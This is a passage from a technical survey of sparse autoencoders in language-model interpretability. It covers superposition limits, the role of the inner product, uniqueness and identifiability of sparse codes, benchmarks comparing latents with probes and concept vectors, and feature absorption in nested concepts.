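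Nonlinear decoding can work with on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. One such method, basis pursuit, finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the dot product does not give this advantage. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower limit as for linear decoding when a decoder decides whether each feature is on or off by comparing a linear score with a fixed threshold, which is how ReLU and JumpReLU encoders select their latents.

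These guarantees cover the worst combination of features and are loose at realistic sizes. With 16,384 features, 50 of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, the random construction needs about 390,000 dimensions, far more than the 16,384 needed to give every feature its own. The lower limit on linear read-out doesn't apply here either, because for these values of k and ε its proof requires at least 2.5 million features. Typical interference is much milder. If 49 other features are active at full strength in random directions of a 2,304-dimensional space, their contributions partly cancel and produce an error of about 0.15.

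Thresholds also help more on average than in the worst case. Shi and colleagues describe two nonnegative features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. A ReLU recovers both correctly whenever only one is active, so its accuracy becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer, while any linear read-out leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner quantify the benefit in an autoencoder whose activation function is an odd power, tᵐ. If each feature is active with probability p, orthogonal storage reduces the loss by order pd, while the best overlapping storage reduces it by order pdᵐ when p is below about d⁻ᵐ and there are more than dᵐ features.

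Garg and colleagues also show how strongly feature vectors can overlap without spoiling the read-out. They start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, a\* and b\*, and define

vᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*, wᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

With λ = 3, any two feature vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own read-out vector. Linear read-out still works because wᵢ · vᵢ is close to 1 and wᵢ · vⱼ is close to 0. This construction needs longer vectors and more dimensions for the same accuracy. If all the vectors must have length one, near-perfect read-out forces different features to be nearly orthogonal. An inner product that gives little weight to the shared direction a\* would also make the vᵢ nearly orthogonal, which is another reason to fix M before measuring.

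### Orthogonality leaves the rotation open

Even if the inner product is known and there are no more features than dimensions, orthogonality does not identify the feature directions. In coordinates where M is the identity, rotating an orthonormal basis gives another orthonormal basis, and every activation is the sum of its components along either one. Whitening the activations doesn't help, because their covariance is still the identity matrix after any rotation.

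We can use sparsity to choose among the rotations, as with the mixed French and legal latents. For example, suppose two features lie along perpendicular axes, and each is independently active 10% of the time with a value of 1 or −1. The table compares the coefficients along the true axes and along axes turned by 45 degrees.

| | True axes | Turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each coefficient | 0.10 | 0.10 |
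| Correlation between them | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of nonzero coefficients | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Average sum of absolute values | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Both pairs of axes give the same variances and correlations, but the true axes give sparser coefficients. Similarly, independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, usually whitens the data and then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. For sparse signals, this means looking for sparse coordinates.

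The method depends on the features being sparse. If each of the two features were active with probability p, the sum of absolute values would average 2p on the true axes and √2(2p − p²) on the turned ones. The average is smaller on the true axes only when p is below 2 − √2, or about 59%. Above that, the L1 penalty is lower on the turned axes. If the coefficients followed independent normal distributions with equal variance, their joint distribution would be the same under every rotation, so sparsity could not identify the true axes.

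Orthogonality determines M, up to the diagonal scaling that Park and colleagues could not fix, when the directions of d mutually separable concepts are known. When only M is known, orthogonality cannot identify the concept directions, because it allows any rotation of them. Sparsity can determine the rotation, and it still applies when there are more features than dimensions and no rotation of a basis could contain them all.

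### When a sparse code is unique

When there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents can reproduce the same activation, even when the dictionary D is known. Sparsity can single one out only if just one of them uses few latents.

Suppose two codes x and x′, each with at most k nonzero values, give the same activation. Then D(x − x′) = 0, and x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero values, so some set of at most 2k decoder vectors is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. Every code with k active latents is therefore the only one that sparse if

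k < spark / 2.

If the condition fails and latents may be negative, some activation has two such codes. In the plane, any two of the vectors a, b and c are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are unique, but codes with two may not be, because a + b = c gives the same activation as c alone.

An invertible change of coordinates A doesn't change the spark, because ADx = 0 exactly when Dx = 0. Random vectors almost surely have the largest possible spark, d + 1. For d = 2,304, this makes codes with up to k = 1,152 nonzero entries unique. But computing the spark of a given large dictionary is infeasible in general.

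Coherence provides a test that one can compute. Suppose s unit vectors are dependent, and let cⱼ be the largest coefficient in absolute value in the combination that gives zero. The dot product of the combination with vector j is also zero, so the other terms must cancel cⱼ. Together they can contribute at most (s − 1)μ|cⱼ|, so s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique whenever

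k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

Unlike the spark, this guarantee depends on the inner product. The French and legal decoder vectors in the earlier example have a cosine of 0.6, so the formula guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 1. But the two vectors are independent, so a code that uses only them is always unique. Under an inner product that makes them orthogonal, μ is zero and the formula guarantees this too. Because uniqueness doesn't depend on the inner product, one may use whichever inner product gives the lowest coherence.

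No choice of M makes the coherence test strong enough for a typical autoencoder. For 16,384 latents, the test guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 26 at the Welch bound of 0.019, and only up to k = 4 at the 0.12 coherence of random directions. Current autoencoders often use 50 or more latents per token, so the test cannot prove that their codes are unique, although they may well be.

An ordinary autoencoder's nonnegative latents remove some ambiguities but not all. Two opposite decoder vectors, such as those for male and female, give a dictionary a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2. If latents could be negative, either vector alone could represent the same activation, but with nonnegative latents only one can. However, Shi and colleagues point out that three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero when all are equally active, which is the same activation as when none are active.

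Exact uniqueness is also not enough when the reconstruction has an error, because two nearly dependent sets of vectors can then fit equally well. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Agreement on the dictionary therefore doesn't ensure agreement on the codes. A stronger condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, prevents this by requiring

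(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every sufficiently sparse x and some small δ. Any small group of decoder vectors then has to be nearly orthogonal. The length of Dx depends on the inner product, so this condition does too.

### Learning the dictionary itself

An autoencoder has to find the dictionary as well as the codes, so features must appear in the activations in different combinations. Suppose that activations from texts about French law fill the plane spanned by the French and legal vectors, and that activations from French questions fill the plane spanned by the French and question vectors. The two planes meet in a line, which is the French direction. This argument depends only on where the planes intersect, and a change of coordinates preserves intersections, so it works equally well whether the angle between the French and legal vectors is 53 or 90 degrees. But if French and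 legal content always occurred together, the data would determine only the plane spanned by their vectors, and other pairs of vectors in that plane could represent the data equally well.

Nelson and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem about two autoencoders trained on the same distribution. They check the restricted isometry property only where it matters, on the latents active in either of two observed texts. They also assume that

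- for every latent, some pairs of texts have only that latent in common,
- any two latents can occur in separate texts that share no latents, and
- the strengths of the latents active together vary independently enough to fill a region and not just a line or a surface.

If both autoencoders also reconstruct every activation to within a small error, their dictionaries and codes approximately agree, up to the order and signs of the latents, and the disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nested concepts violate the first assumption, because two texts that share "mammal" also share "animal".

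Nelson and colleagues tested how often training runs agree on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Two TopK autoencoders had an average cosine of only 0.61 between matched decoder vectors, and only 11% of the latents that either run activated were active in both. The true coefficients could be negative, which TopK autoencoders don't allow. A version with signed latents raised the figures to 0.94 and 49%. Adding an encoder that refines its answer in several steps brought both above 99%. (It also had a penalty on poorly conditioned dictionaries, but the penalty alone had made almost no difference.)

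The ordinary autoencoder did better on activations from the language model Pythia-160M than on the artificial data, scoring 0.81 and 40%. Signed latents raised these to 0.87 and 63%. But the multi-step encoder, which had the lowest reconstruction error, gave slightly less consistent results than the ordinary one. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

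*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a less tidy artificial dataset, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions that are correlated and partly hierarchical. None of the five autoencoder designs tested recovered the features perfectly, and complete recovery was impossible because the autoencoders had only 4,096 latents. One design, which picks its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features, because it used the overlaps between vectors to reduce the error. A more powerful encoder, such as this one, therefore does not guarantee better features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines what properties any optimal dictionary must have, regardless of how the data were produced and without assuming that a true dictionary exists.

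### Bi-orthogonality

The condition for disentangled features, wᵢ · vⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ, does not depend on a choice of inner product. For an autoencoder with encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D, it means that every off-diagonal entry of ED is zero, and ED stays the same under any change of coordinates.

If there are at most d decoder vectors and they are linearly independent, an encoder that satisfies this bi-orthogonality always exists. With exactly d vectors, that encoder is E = D⁻¹. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) derives that the encoder rows and decoder columns of an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also form a bi-orthogonal basis where the autoencoder reconstructs the data correctly.

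Orthogonality is a special case of bi-orthogonality. If the decoder vectors d₁, d₂, … are orthogonal under M, each read-out Mdᵢ has zero dot product with every decoder vector except dᵢ. Here M turns added vectors into read-outs. The causal inner product does the reverse because it measures angles between read-outs.

With n latents and n > d, the rank of ED rules out exact bi-orthogonality. If every latent responds to its own decoder vector and to no other, ED is a diagonal matrix without zeros on the diagonal, and its rank is n. But ED maps latents through a space of d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. Borobia and colleagues show how far the condition must fail. For at least one pair of latents,

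|eᵢ · dⱼ| / |eᵢ · dᵢ| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))),

the same number as in the Welch bound. One has to divide by the latent's response to its own vector, since otherwise one could make the interference look small by shrinking the encoder. The 0.019 for 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions is therefore a limit for every encoder, including those whose vectors point away from the decoder vectors.

The encoder vector that minimises the sum of squared interference for latent i is a multiple of (DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ. The matrix (DDᵀ)⁻¹ is the M from the beginning of the section, but here there are too many vectors for it to make them all orthogonal. Borobia and colleagues computed the interference that remains with this encoder for 40 released matrices, 24 of them decoders of sparse autoencoders. The interference exceeded the minimum by 0.6% to 20%, and in every case the excess was larger than in a random code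 of the same shape.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the condition to hold for all pairs at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that any linearly independent set of active latents has an exact bi-orthogonal encoder, in which each latent's read-out is unaffected by the others, but that different sets need different encoders. In the plane, a read-out for a = (1, 0) that is unaffected by b = (0, 1) has to be a multiple of (1, 0), while one that is unaffected by c = (1, 1) has to be a multiple of (1, −1). A single encoder vector can't meet both requirements, so it works best when it is least affected by the latents that are often active together with its own.

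Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. When they forced every encoder vector to equal its decoder vector and removed the bias, frequently co-active latents became nearly orthogonal, while the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training. With a separate encoder, many frequently co-active latents had decoder vectors at acute angles, but the dot products between one latent's encoder vector and the other's decoder vector stayed close to zero. Training therefore tended to make co-active latents approximately bi-orthogonal, and it made their decoder vectors orthogonal only when tying the encoder to the decoder left no other way to separate them.

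## Comparing learned features with known concept directions

Researchers can test whether a trained dictionary contains the directions they find from labelled examples, but the result depends on which vectors they compare. A linear probe corresponds to an encoder vector because both are used to read a concept from the activation, while a difference of means corresponds to a decoder vector because both can be added to the activation. Word-pair directions are also read-outs, but they apply at the model's last step, while most sparse autoencoders work on earlier layers.

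A probe can have low cosine similarity with a decoder vector even if both represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give sparsity as one reason. Activations cluster around a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder vector lay close to that direction would fire on almost every text. Sparsity therefore pushes encoder vectors nearly perpendicular to the mean, regardless of where the decoder vectors point.

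### Matching latents with differences of means

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared concept directions with the decoder vectors of a public sparse autoencoder at one layer of GPT-2-small. For each of 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts that express the concept and eight that don't, took the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and found the decoder vector with the largest absolute cosine similarity to that difference. Only seven concepts had a match of 0.5 or more, and one of the seven matching latents never fired on the prompts for its concept.

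A cosine of 0.5 between a concept vector and a decoder vector is far above chance. GPT-2-small has 768 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the nearest neighbour among 16,384 random directions in a space of that size has an average cosine of about 0.15. But 0.5 is still a loose match, because only a quarter of the concept vector's squared length lies along the decoder vector.

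Some of the mismatch probably comes from the concept vectors. A mean over eight prompts is noisy, and the difference between means also captures anything else that separates the two sets of prompts. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive and negative cosines of 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value. Such collisions became more frequent when Bal added countries whose prompts all followed one template, which suggests that prompt wording contributes. Bal leaves the cause open. The latent could also represent something all these texts share, or the dictionary could be too coarse to separate the concepts.

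### Several latents for one concept

A concept that no single latent matches well may be spread over many latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M to see which carry information about whether a film review is positive. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated an artificial copy with the same correlations but no connection to the labels, and kept the latent only if a sparse classifier gave it clearly more weight than its copy. 129 latents passed the threshold, which was meant to allow no more than 10% false selections.

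That count is approximate because the copies are generated as if latent values were normally distributed, but latents are exactly zero on many texts. The count also includes every latent that helps the classifier. These may include latents for praise, boredom or particular insults, which need not be fragments of a single sentiment direction.

Several latents can also have similar decoder directions. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either decoder vector to prompts on which neither latent was active raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount.

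In feature sharding, two latents share a meaning and have closely aligned decoder vectors but fire in largely separate places. About 22% of pairs with closely aligned decoder vectors fired in largely separate places. In another 15%, one latent fired mostly where the other also fired, which can happen in absorption too. A difference-of-means direction for the shared meaning would match both decoder vectors of a sharded pair, but neither latent would fire on all the texts that express that meaning.

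### Detection and steering

Comparing vectors by how well each performs a task avoids having to choose a cosine threshold. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took sets of 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and tested several methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test texts included hard cases in which a related word appears in a different sense.

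The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Wu and colleagues used a latent's encoder vector to detect the concept and its decoder vector to steer.

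| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means beat the latents at both detection and steering. It matched the probe at detection but steered more than twice as well. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the best probe was never the best steering direction.

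In the two rows for latents, choosing the latent from labelled texts instead of by its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many concepts had a suitable latent that the published labels did not identify. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result partly reflects the labels. Steering did not improve, however, so the latent whose encoder vector best detects a concept does not necessarily have the best decoder vector for adding it.

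*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is a more favourable test of the autoencoder, because the classifiers can use the latent representation rather than a single labelled latent. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, the study covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

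Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the information an autoencoder loses in reconstruction. This is only a partial explanation, since a classifier trained on few examples might gain more from good coordinates than it loses from a small reconstruction error. The tests with scarce data are therefore more damaging, because meaningful latents should have helped most there.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. After removing rare tags and latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best latent–tag pairs in each forum. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so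 latents that detected a topic well usually also steered towards it.

The results are not directly comparable because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which their procedure had found a good latent, while AxBench fixed its list of concepts beforehand. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent on 20 instructions and present this as a change from AxBench, but AxBench also reports choosing a strength for each concept, using fewer instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen's baselines did not include a difference of means for the same Stack Exchange tags, so their study shows that well-chosen latents can steer, but not whether they steer better than a concept vector from the same labels.

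Changing the encoder can also improve detection. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), scoring activations by cosine instead of dot product in the encoder improved the best single-latent probe by 5–7% in TopK autoencoders.

### Angles between decoder vectors

In one public autoencoder for GPT-2-small, decoder vectors lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than random vectors would. The same holds for their tenth- and hundredth-nearest neighbours, so a few duplicates can't explain the clustering. This is consistent with the excess interference that Borobia and colleagues measured in released decoders.

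Zhang and Wang searched for redundant latents in more than 600 autoencoders, counting two latents as redundant if their decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, that is 19 times the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors, so random vectors practically never come this close.

The redundant pairs were concentrated among dominant latents, which contribute the largest share of total latent activity. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant neighbours per latent as the average active latent. Dominant latents were also slightly harder to describe. Given a latent's description, a language model correctly ranked three texts by activation 61.8% of the time for dominant latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 17% for guessing. The geometry partly reflects meaning, since latents with closer decoder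 vectors tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42).

Uniformly random vectors are a strict baseline because activations don't spread evenly across all dimensions. Suppose nearly all the variation in a 768-dimensional space lies in 50 equally important dimensions. Random vectors drawn from those 50 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, compared with 0.04 in the full space. A dictionary fitted to such activations would look much less orthogonal than uniformly random vectors, even if its latents were unrelated. Whitening the activations would remove this effect, but the cosines reported here use the ordinary dot product, so they reflect both the spread of the activations and any relations between latents.

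The matches with concept vectors also depend on the choice of coordinates, so a threshold such as 0.5 is meaningful only for a given choice. The detection and steering results are easier to interpret because changing coordinates affects neither the latent values nor the model's output.

### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare latents with the true features instead of an estimated concept vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dataset has 16,384 features, of which an average of 34 are active at once. They estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They matched each latent to the feature whose vector had the largest absolute cosine similarity with the latent's decoder vector, then tested whether the latent fired when that feature was present.

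They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's firings where the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires). The best autoencoder design reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision. Stronger correlations between features improved the reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents merge features that occur together.

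Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders are responsible for the weak results, because the features in this benchmark really are linear directions. The probes partly support this conclusion, since a linear read-out can detect the common features almost perfectly. But the probes had labels, and the autoencoders had too few latents for all the features. This shortage imitates a language model, where the number of features is unknown and presumably larger than the number of latents, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how well the same designs would do with enough latents.

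Bal's audit used a much smaller artificial model that had to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The model represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. Bal trained a good TopK autoencoder with four active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13, and matched each of the 22 features to the decoder vector with the largest absolute cosine. Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times and called a match causally inert if the matched latent never fired.

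The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 in the poor autoencoder were inert. That figure comes from 17 inert matches among all 22, whether or not they passed the threshold, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing. The abstract's figure for the good autoencoder is 9%. In a later run with stricter control over the arithmetic, three of the 18 features that passed in the poor autoencoder were inert, or 17%. In the good autoencoder, all 22 passed and two were inert.

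All five inert matches in that run have the same cause. The artificial model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, as in the toy model of superposition. The autoencoder learned one latent for both features in a pair, and ReLU lets it fire for only one of them. The other feature still counts as recovered, with an absolute cosine of up to 0.9998, even though the decoder vector points the opposite way. A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches, so the audit is mainly evidence against ignoring the sign.

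The inert latents could still be used for steering. Setting one to a negative value, which its encoder can never produce, raised the missing feature 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. So for a contrast such as male versus female, a decoder vector can match the concept direction almost perfectly and can be used to add either value, even though its latent detects only one of them.

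### Repeated training and untrained models

A match between a learned feature and a concept direction would mean more if it recurred in every training run. Nelson and colleagues found only partial agreement between two runs on Pythia-160M. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

Average scores can be stable even when dictionaries divide the same activations differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every design with five random seeds, and for most designs the spread in F1 was too small to see on a plot. Results varied much more in Bal's experiment. In the original runs of the poor autoencoder, about 11% of the 22 features passed the threshold of 0.90, but in a later run with the same settings, 18 of them (82%) did. Counts from a single run of such a small model therefore deserve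 little weight.

Another check is to train an autoencoder on a model with random weights. Bricken and colleagues did this with a transformer and found that many of the latents each fired on a single token. The activations of such a model still depend on the current token, so a latent that matches a word-like concept is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

AxBench contains many concepts of this type. Wu and colleagues note that the labels tend towards single tokens, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, almost the same as the latents chosen with labelled texts. Concepts that don't depend on particular words would make a better test. Repeating Bal's search on an untrained GPT-2 would also improve the test by showing how many of the seven matches come from the vocabulary alone.

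### Days of the week

Some features have no single direction to match. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, and different dog breeds are parts that never occur together. In GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week form a circle that is hard to split in either way.

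Researchers found the circle of days of the week by grouping decoder vectors with high cosine similarity, keeping only the latents in one group, and plotting what they reconstructed. Sparsity explains why a circle takes up many latents. Two latents could span its plane, but most days would then need both, and some would need negative values. With a separate latent for each day, only one needs to be active at a time.

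The resulting decoder vectors are far from orthogonal. Engels and colleagues observe that the days actually lie on a cone, because they also share a component that varies with overall strength. Suppose that seven decoder vectors are spaced evenly around the cone and that their shared part is as long as their circular part. Two vectors separated by an angle θ on the circle then have a cosine of

(1 + cos θ) / 2,

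which is 0.81 for neighbouring days and 0.05 for days three apart. Some of the near-duplicates in a dictionary may therefore be neighbouring points on a curve, rather than copies of one feature.

Word pairs fail in a different way for the days of the week, which the model represents in order around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday point in directions 51 degrees apart, and the seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so no single vector can stand for "the next day". Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use them to count forward.

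Their definition also depends on Euclidean geometry, since it allows only rotations and shifts. Stretching the plane at an angle can turn two independent quantities into a pair that no rotation separates. Whether a feature counts as irreducible can therefore depend on the inner product, though the order of the days around a closed loop doesn't.

### Discovering unknown concepts

After the negative results on detection and steering, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a concept the researcher has already named, so a probe, a difference of means or a prompt is the natural tool. Sparse autoencoders have done well on tasks where the researcher has to find the concept. Examples include finding which concepts in a news headline predict how many readers engage with it, which concepts in a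 congressional speech predict the speaker's party, and what a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

This is a good account of why the evidence looks mixed, and it lowers the standard a latent has to meet. If a latent labelled "surprise" predicts engagement, a researcher can have people or a language model mark headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. The latent doesn't need to activate on every surprising headline or lie along the best steering direction. But its label does need to be right, or at least testable, and the gap between 0.695 and 0.917 in AxBench suggests that labels are often the weak point.

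The reply leaves open whether latents and concept directions are the same features. A latent can lead to a true hypothesis even if it covers only part of a concept or mixes two that often occur together. Explaining how a model computes something requires a closer match between latents and concepts, because a missing or split latent leaves a gap in the explanation.

Methods that start from labels can now also cover long lists of concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts from pairs of contrasting stories, and Wu and colleagues released difference-of-means vectors for about 16,000. These methods still need a list of concepts supplied in advance, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of a sparse autoencoder.

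## Nested concepts, where sparsity favours overlapping features

Every dog is an animal, so the dog-specific part of an activation occurs only with the animal part. For nested concepts like these, the sparsest dictionary has overlapping features rather than orthogonal ones.

Let p = (1, 0) be the direction for "animal" and c = (0, 1) the part specific to dogs. A token about a dog has the activation (1, 1), and a token about any other animal has (1, 0). Two dictionaries each reconstruct both activations exactly.

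| | Orthogonal dictionary | Overlapping dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.71 |
| Latent values for another animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values for a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of the values for a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

The overlapping dictionary needs one latent for a dog instead of two, and its L1 penalty on dogs is 29% lower, so training for sparsity favours it. But its first latent, which seems to stand for "animal" because it fires on cats and horses, never fires on dogs. In this failure, called absorption, the more specific latent takes over part of the general one's meaning.

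The overlapping pair works only because c never occurs without p. If p stood for "red" and c for "triangular", a blue triangle would have the activation (0, 1), and the overlapping pair could reconstruct it only with a negative latent value. An autoencoder with a spare latent may still learn a separate one for red triangles, a problem known as feature composition. With nested concepts, the overlapping pair represents every dog with one fewer active latent, without adding a latent to the autoencoder.

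### Why another inner product does not help

The overlapping vectors are orthogonal under the inner product defined by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which also made the sex and language directions orthogonal in the four-word model. But as with the French and legal latents, changing the inner product doesn't change any latent values, so the "animal" latent is still inactive on every dog.

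The overlapping dictionary even satisfies bi-orthogonality. Its encoder vectors are (1, −1) for "animal" and (0, 1.41) for "dog", and each has zero dot product with the other latent's decoder vector. Neither condition reveals the problem, because the problem is which latents fire on which texts.

Training under a different inner product M would not remove the incentive either. Let ‖·‖ be length under M, and suppose every decoder vector has length one. The latent values for a dog then add up to ‖p‖ + ‖c‖ with the first dictionary and ‖p + c‖ with the second. The second sum is smaller for every M by the triangle inequality, because p and c are not parallel. If the sparsity rule instead counts active latents, the second dictionary uses one and the first uses two, whatever M is.

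The example has the geometry of the hierarchical orthogonality theorem, with (1, 0) as the animal vector, (1, 1) as the dog vector and c as their difference. Park and colleagues predicted from this geometry that sparse autoencoder latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would be strongly collinear and might be hard to disentangle. They suggested representing "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead. If those three parts are orthogonal and equally long, "animal" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "mammal" and "bird", and "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

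They did not train an autoencoder to test this, and the dog example suggests that collinearity is not the main difficulty. An encoder can tell dogs from other animals even when the decoder vectors overlap. The overlapping dog vector may even be better for steering. Adding a multiple of (1, 1) to an activation of zero produces a dog, whereas adding c alone produces something that has the dog-specific part but isn't an animal. The harm is to detection, because anyone using the "animal" latent to find texts about animals would miss texts about dogs.

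### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily on the way from the orthogonal dictionary to an overlapping one. Their intermediate dictionaries have the decoder vectors p and c + δp and the encoder vectors p − δc and c, with δ rising from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is exact throughout, and the latent values for a dog add up to 2 − δ. If the decoder vectors also have to have length one, the sum becomes

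1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which still falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption without passing through a worse dictionary.

They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four orthogonal features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but learned the overlapping pair when one feature occurred only together with another. The nesting didn't have to be strict. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on their joint occurrences, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

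Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in a language model. The word "short" always starts with S, so the concept "short" is nested within the concept "starts with S", and the correct first letter is known for every word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words, trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at those words, and looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

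One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed about as much along the probe direction. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. The ablation had no significant effect when the latent's component along the probe was removed first, which is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed component.

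They counted a case as absorption when the probe recognised the letter, none of the main latents for that letter fired, and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the spelling when ablated. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed meaning. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17, because attention has already copied the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe direction instead of using ablation.

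Feature splitting is related to absorption but milder. One autoencoder had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Together they covered the letter, so a researcher who found both would miss little. Absorption is harder to notice because the exceptions look arbitrary, and the usual labelling method is unlikely to reveal texts on which a latent should have fired but didn't.

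Absorption is easy to find in spelling, since any latent for a single word implies a first letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, an autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

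### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as autoencoders get wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow autoencoders have a different problem, which they call hedging. An autoencoder with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features together, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

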